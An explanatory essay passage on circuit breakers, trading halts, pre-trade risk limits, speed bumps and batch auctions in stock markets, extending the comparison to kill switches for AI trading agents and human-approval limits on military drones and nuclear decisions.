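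The bands worked very badly on the morning of August 24, 2015, when a sell-off in Asia spread to the United States. The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. If such a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, traders normally buy the fund and sell the basket, which closes the gap. But according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards kept nearly half of the shares the funds held from trading at the opening. Traders couldn't be sure what the funds were worth, and many stopped bidding.

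The bands set off 1,278 pauses that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Four-fifths of such products had none. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses came from a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of liquidity. Funds that normally moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. Missing share prices can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though all of those shares had opened on time.

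Restarting trading after a pause also caused trouble. ICI, which represents American fund companies, complained that exchanges had no common procedure for it. Suppose a fund share worth $100 reopens at $70 because few buyers have returned. With a 10% band around the new price, it can rise only to $77 before trading pauses again, which holds the price below what the share is worth.

Exchanges have since improved their reopening auctions so that if buyers and sellers can't agree on a price within a set range, the auction runs longer and the range widens. In March 2020 some exchanges had this procedure and others didn't, and funds that reopened without it were more likely to pause again within half an hour. The comparison is imperfect because different exchanges list different funds, but it suggests that the reopening procedure matters as much as the rule that triggers a halt.

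### Halting the whole market

A market-wide halt avoids the problem of pausing the shares a fund holds while the fund itself keeps trading. American exchanges adopted one in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day, and have struggled since then to decide how large a fall should trigger it.

On October 27, 1997, a fall of about 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. When the market reopened, prices dropped again, and within 24 minutes they reached a second threshold, which closed the market for the day at a loss of about 7%. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low. The exchanges raised the lowest to 10%, which was too high to stop trading during the Flash Crash, when the Dow fell by about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading that afternoon, because the rule did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

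A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in ten days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March 9** | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| **March 12** | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| **March 16** | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
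| **March 18** | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Quoted prices became steadier afterwards. The group was partly assessing its own work, because it consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, with advisers from firms such as Citadel Securities and Virtu.

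The halts clearly worked mechanically. It is harder to say whether they were what calmed prices, since prices are often jumpy at the opening and settle down anyway, and there is no March 9 without a halt for comparison. The market fell further after all four halts, but that doesn't necessarily mean they failed, because they were meant to give people time to think about the news, which was terrible.

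The Chicago futures exchange relied on a telephone call because it did not receive the automatic halt message. Its staff stopped trading by hand about a minute late, and about 4,400 contracts changed hands during the delays. Unless a halt covers every exchange, traders can keep trading where it doesn't apply. In 2016, for example, Chicago paused its sterling futures, but the currency kept falling elsewhere.

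### Selling before the halt

A halt may also encourage people to sell before it starts. Suppose a fund has to sell some shares today. Selling immediately would push the price down and cost it 1%. If it waits, it can sell gradually at no extra cost, but it expects to lose 5% if the market closes for the day first. The fund should sell at once if it thinks the chance of a closure is above 20%. Its sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers a closure, which gives the next fund more reason to sell. Traders call this the magnet effect.

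A short halt causes less of a rush. If being stuck for 15 minutes would cost the fund only 1.25%, the fund should wait unless it thinks a halt is more than 80% likely.

China's experience in January 2016 seems to show the magnet effect. Under its new rule, a 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both thresholds on the rule's first day, January 4, and again on January 7, when it closed within a couple of minutes of reopening. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the regulator then suspended the rule, saying its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". China had repeated the American mistake of 1997 by setting a low first threshold and putting the one that ended the day's trading just beyond it.

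Studies of those four days disagree. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price discovery and added to volatility. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. The regulator said the rule was not the main reason for the slump, which seems right, because Chinese shares fell a long way that month after the rule was dropped.

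The American evidence is disputed too. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which investors fear being stuck with shares they can't sell, so prices have to fall further to attract buyers. In data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, they found that volatility rose at an accelerating rate and trading increased as the market got closer to a halt. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found the opposite behaviour in March 2020, when traders held back from aggressive orders just before the halts.

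The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group argued that a magnet effect would have pulled prices to the next threshold, whereas the index turned back after falling 6.1% on March 11 and 12.2% on March 16, short of the 13% threshold. This argument is weak, because a magnet effect could make a fall steeper without always carrying it to the threshold. But the evidence from Chen and colleagues also has a weakness. In the seven years after the price bands began, the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on only five days, all in March 2020. Their evidence on trading close to the threshold must therefore come largely from a single fortnight, when prices would have been volatile with or without a halt.

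I don't think this evidence shows either that the magnet effect is a myth or that it caused China's market closures.

The effect probably exists, and its size probably depends on how long the halt lasts and how often ordinary news brings the market near the threshold.

Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes a South Korean system that starts with "sidecars", which temporarily restrict only program trading. If the main index still falls 8%, all trading stops for 20 minutes. On July 28 the sidecars were triggered first, but the index still fell 8% and trading stopped. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported another halt the next day, the eighth of the year, and Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) describes one on October 15. The July falls followed worries about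 oil prices and spending on AI, so a pause could give investors time to think but not remove their reasons for selling.

Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that thresholds should be wider in markets that normally move more. He would also rather look for direct signs of disorder than rely on prices alone, and he saw no obvious signs in March 2020. Chicago's five-second pause in the Flash Crash fits that approach. The exchange's computer triggered it after calculating that a chain of automatic sell orders was about to push the price too far, and buyers came back when it ended. This is only one case, but it is the best evidence that a very short halt can stop a runaway fall caused by a lack of buyers rather than bad news.

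### Limits inside a firm

A trading firm can stop its own orders without waiting for an exchange to do it. A pre-trade risk limit checks each order before it leaves the firm and blocks any that is too large or would put too much of the firm's money at risk.

In 2012, Knight Capital's unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the SEC found that no automatic control enforced it. Knight's trading program was acquiring roughly $2.5 million of positions a second, so automatic enforcement would have stopped it in about a second.

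A limit that people can click past is not much better. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it outright. The rest triggered only a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which just the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader overrode them. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order, and several European markets briefly plunged.

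Firms have good reason to protect themselves by checking orders, but each check takes a little time. Before 2010, some American brokers let their fastest clients send orders to exchanges without any checks, because a broker that insisted on them would have lost business to others. The SEC had to require the checks from every broker. Such a rule slows all the fast firms, so none of them loses speed relative to the others.

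Risk limits can still make a market-wide crash worse, as they did in 2010 by taking buyers out of the market. A limit on how fast a firm may sell would weaken the feedback that deepens a crash, while a limit that makes the firm stop buying or sell everything could strengthen it.

### Slowing the race, or ending it

Halts and risk limits don't stop traders from racing to trade at stale prices. IEX, which became an American stock exchange in 2016, sends every incoming order through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. Some traders tell IEX to keep their offers in line with prices elsewhere. The exchange's own computer isn't subject to this delay, so when those prices jump, it moves the offers before orders aimed at the old prices get through the coil.

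The coil delays an ordinary market maker's cancellation as much as a sniper's order, so it doesn't help the market maker cancel an offer before a sniper trades on it. In 2020 the SEC let IEX protect some of these offers too, by repricing them automatically when a formula predicts that the price is about to change. Citadel Securities challenged the decision in court and lost.

An exchange can also delay only the traders who want to take offers. Alpha, a Canadian exchange, did this in 2015 with a delay of one to three milliseconds. Its market makers could see a large order start trading elsewhere and withdraw their offers before the rest of it arrived. That helps them avoid snipers, but a pension fund may find that some of the shares it saw on its screen are gone. A speed bump that slows only traders taking offers can therefore shift costs from market makers to ordinary investors.

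A batch auction removes more of the prize for being fastest. Budish and colleagues proposed collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matching them all at a single price. In the earlier race for 200 shares offered at £10.01 and suddenly worth £10.02, all three snipers' orders would arrive in the same batch. They would have to outbid one another, which would raise the price to about £10.02. The market maker would lose almost nothing, even if it never cancelled its offer.

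Being slightly faster also becomes almost worthless. If news arrives at a random moment, a 10-microsecond lead matters only if the auction closes during that lead, about once in 10,000 times.

Taiwan's stock exchange ran on auctions for years, most recently every five seconds. On March 23, 2020, it switched to continuous trading, which most other exchanges already used. Markets around the world were then near the bottom of the pandemic crash, so a simple comparison of trading costs before and after the switch would mostly measure the effects of the pandemic. Five seconds is also 50 times as long as a tenth of a second, so Taiwan's results may not apply to auctions held that often. Taiwan's experience shows that a large stock market can run on auctions, but it is much weaker evidence for the estimate that ending latency arbitrage would make trading about 17% cheaper.

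It also shows that an exchange may abandon the brake. Many exchanges earn money by selling faster connections and data, which would be worth less if speed didn't matter. An exchange that switches to auctions while its rivals don't also risks losing traders who want to deal immediately. In Europe, Cboe has offered short auctions alongside continuous trading since 2015, but traders still compete on speed in continuous trading. Only a regulator could end that competition across a whole market, and none has done so.

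Auctions would not prevent crashes either. An auction every tenth of a second would slow a chain of reactions, but it would still allow 6,000 rounds in ten minutes. That is more than enough for a crash to develop if each reaction sets off a larger one (a gain above one).

### A kill switch for trading agents

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets full of AI agents would need "guardrails", similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty models caused a meltdown. She thought it unrealistic to involve a person in everything an agent does. In September, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

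British trading firms already have to be able to cancel all their own orders at once. A switch for the whole market would be new, and in the speech Breeden raised it only as a question to explore in simulations. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that British MPs had criticised the authorities in January for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI in finance.

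The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that the Bank's advisers discussed in February whether AI agents might act too quickly for kill switches and circuit breakers to keep up. Some members also worried that a kill switch could shut down something critical by accident.

A kill switch that stops only the agents could even deepen a crash. Suppose investors want to sell 100 shares and buy 80, and agents account for 30 of the sales and 40 of the purchases. Switching off the agents leaves 70 shares for sale and buyers for only 40, so the gap grows from 20 to 30. Whoever holds the switch would have to find out within minutes whether the agents were buying or selling more. Stopping everybody avoids that problem, but then the kill switch is just a market-wide halt that a person triggers.

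### What one army can do alone

Armed forces can impose some brakes on themselves. The most obvious is requiring a person to approve each shot. How much this disadvantages them depends on how much time they have. If 20 drones will arrive in a minute and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, 14 drones get through. A rival that doesn't wait for approval has an advantage in that minute. When the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, the delay hardly matters, and a rival gains little by skipping approval.

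Approval can also fail without anyone noticing. The Patriot crews in 2003 could have held their fire, but they had learned to trust the screen. If officers always approve, the approval step adds delay but little protection.

A force could require human approval for only some actions. Its machines might shoot down incoming drones by themselves but need permission to attack the ships that launched them. Automatic defence provokes little further response, while an automatic counter-attack can start a chain of retaliation. This seems to be the most promising compromise, though it depends on the other side being able to tell defence from attack.

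Commanders can also set limits beforehand on where, when and at what a machine may fire. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended limits of this kind in 2021. Suppose one drone is allowed to search 10 square kilometres for half an hour, and another 1,000 square kilometres for ten hours. If objects that a drone could mistake for a target are spread evenly, the second drone has 2,000 times as many opportunities for a mistake. Confining a drone to a small area also stops a clash from spreading, because the drone can't leave to attack elsewhere.

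Ships' guns such as the Phalanx have worked under similar limits for decades, although the limits didn't prevent the Phalanx's friendly-fire accidents in the 1990s. There is much less experience with drones that search for targets over a wide area. Users lose some targets because of the limits, since an enemy can leave the area, and jamming may prevent a drone from determining its location.

Distance adds delay, as a speed bump does. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses one kilometre in 36 seconds and 50 kilometres in half an hour, which is long enough for a telephone call. A navy can keep its drones 50 kilometres back without anyone's permission, but it may give up control of the water in between.

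White wants commanders to go further and make restraint the automatic response to uncertainty. A system with too little confidence in what it has detected would take a defensive position or go into "silent standby", and filters would warn the commander of possible false signals from the enemy. Suppose nine out of ten ambiguous alarms in a standoff are false. Machines that hold their fire would suffer a real attack in one case out of ten, but machines that shoot would attack someone who wasn't attacking them in the other nine.

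In a crisis, losing a few drones is usually the less harmful mistake. But an enemy who learns that confusion makes the drones stand down has a reason to cause confusion just before a real attack. White would relax the setting in a fast defensive battle, but someone must first notice that the standoff has become a battle. His proposal is a few weeks old, and no force has shown that it works against an opponent trying to exploit it.

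### What takes two

Other brakes need the rival's cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how long messages between their leaders could take. A hotline can help leaders interpret a ten-second exchange of fire afterwards, but it can't interrupt one. It also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

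Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Their navies had been harassing each other, and the agreement set rules for encounters between ships and a way to discuss what had gone wrong. He thinks the 1972 agreement slightly reduced the risk of accidental war. Under the new one, states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that if a system did something unintended, the other side would be more likely to believe it was an accident.

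Software makes this harder. Two captains whose ships nearly collide can both see what happened, but nobody can tell from a drone's flight whether a person was controlling it, so a state could attack on purpose and blame a bug. A rival could also use shared information about how the drones behave against them. Horowitz expects such an agreement, which is still only a proposal, to work best in peacetime. If it got the two sides' officers talking regularly before a clash, it might be worth having even if neither believed everything the other said.

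States have gone further with nuclear weapons, at least in words. Horowitz, writing in spring 2026, lists France, Britain, the United States and China as having said that they will not hand key decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Russia is not on his list. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control. Sixty countries have endorsed a broader declaration on the responsible military use of AI. When Horowitz wrote, these were political commitments, and an international commission's call for legally binding limits was still a recommendation.

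A country with secure submarines gives up very little by making such a pledge and would have little to gain from breaking it. Horowitz expects countries that fear losing their weapons in a first strike to be less willing to make one, although they are the most tempted by an automatic response. Countries also can't inspect a rival's launch software to check whether it is keeping the pledge.

The pledges also cover only the decision, not the information behind it. A government could keep its promise while machines detected an apparent attack, estimated how likely it was to be real and ranked the possible responses. Like Petrov, the officer who received this information would have to decide whether to believe it, and might have only a few minutes to do so.
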